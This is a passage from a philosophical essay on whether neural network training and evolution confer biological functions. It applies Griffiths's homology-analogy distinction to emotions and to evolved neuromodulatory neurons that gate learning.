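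A network trained by gradient descent is a real-life version of the matching network designed by hand, provided that training doesn't confer functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training does confer them, because it is a form of artificial selection in which a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing error. The paper's main caveat is that mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction of lower error. This difference seems less important than it sounds. If zebras' mutations had been biased towards stripes, stripes would still have spread because they deterred flies.

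Garson's definition raises a harder problem because it requires some things to outlast others in a population. Gradient descent changes a single network, and the earlier versions of that network don't compete with the later ones. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) places the competition inside the network, where training stabilises the "fittest" weight configurations. The paper calls this conceptually analogous to selection, which is a weaker claim than saying that some parts of the network survived at the expense of others. If the analogy is close enough to give trained modulators functions, evolved modulators have no advantage in this respect. If it isn't, an evolved network and a trained one could gate learning in the same way, but only the evolved one would have a selected function.

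### Analogues without a common ancestor

The philosopher Paul Griffiths also thinks that history matters, but the history he has in mind is descent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Emotion* classifies his view as "Historical, but Not Adaptationist". His *Is Emotion a Natural Kind?* relies on the distinction between homologues, which descend from a common ancestral form, and analogues, which are alike because selection adapted them to the same role. Human hips are homologous to a horse's hips, while the wings of bats and birds are analogous as wings because flight evolved separately in the two groups.

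Griffiths applies the distinction between homology and analogy to what psychologists call basic emotions, the quick, automatic responses that people share with many other vertebrates. Fear in people and rats is homologous, so neuroscientists can learn a good deal about how the human brain processes danger by studying rats. Rats and octopuses also both respond to danger, but their fear is analogous. The same problem can have several solutions, so the mechanisms are likely to differ more the more closely one looks. Griffiths calls such similarities "shallow".

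He also argues that "emotion" is not a single scientific category. He compares it to "jade", a word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which geologists have to study separately. A flash of anger at being poked in the back and guilt that lasts through months of a failing marriage are both emotions, but what we discover about one may not hold for the other. Anyone claiming that an evolved signal resembles emotion would therefore have to specify which kind.

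On this classification, an evolved modulatory neuron can be an analogue of an animal's dopamine system but never a homologue, because the two have no common ancestor. The same is true of the evolved network's hand-written twin, which doesn't descend from an animal either. Montague and colleagues modelled the bees' neuron P on a real honeybee neuron, and Niv and colleagues then reused it. The design was passed on through published papers rather than by reproduction, so P is a copy of the honeybee neuron's design but not its homologue.

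Homology exists within a simulation. Agents late in a run may have inherited a modulatory neuron from the same ancestor, in which case a recording from one is a reasonable guide to the others. Networks from separate runs have no such common ancestor, even if they perform equally well. In the mazes, their wiring and learning rules varied widely, as Griffiths would expect. Miconi and Kay's networks are a partial exception, because most of the separate runs produced much the same solution. But these networks all had the same fixed architecture, so there were fewer ways for them to differ.

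Many philosophers reject Griffiths's priorities. They define mental states by their causal roles, so they would count an octopus's state as fear if it does what fear does. The disagreement is partly about what we want to predict. Griffiths accepts that categories based on analogy can support useful generalisations about how organisms deal with their environments, but he denies that they are good categories for psychology and neuroscience, which aim to discover mechanisms.

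The lack of a common ancestor is even an advantage when asking why animals have neuromodulated learning. Bats and birds are better evidence that wings help animals fly than two species of bird are, because two birds may have wings only because their ancestor did. Evolved networks could likewise provide independent evidence about gating, although they are less independent of animals than bats are of birds because their designers chose to supply a gate.

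The lack of a common ancestor is a limitation for questions about mechanism. For example, dopamine is involved in wanting, but that gives us no reason to expect the same of a neuron that resembles dopamine only in gating learning.
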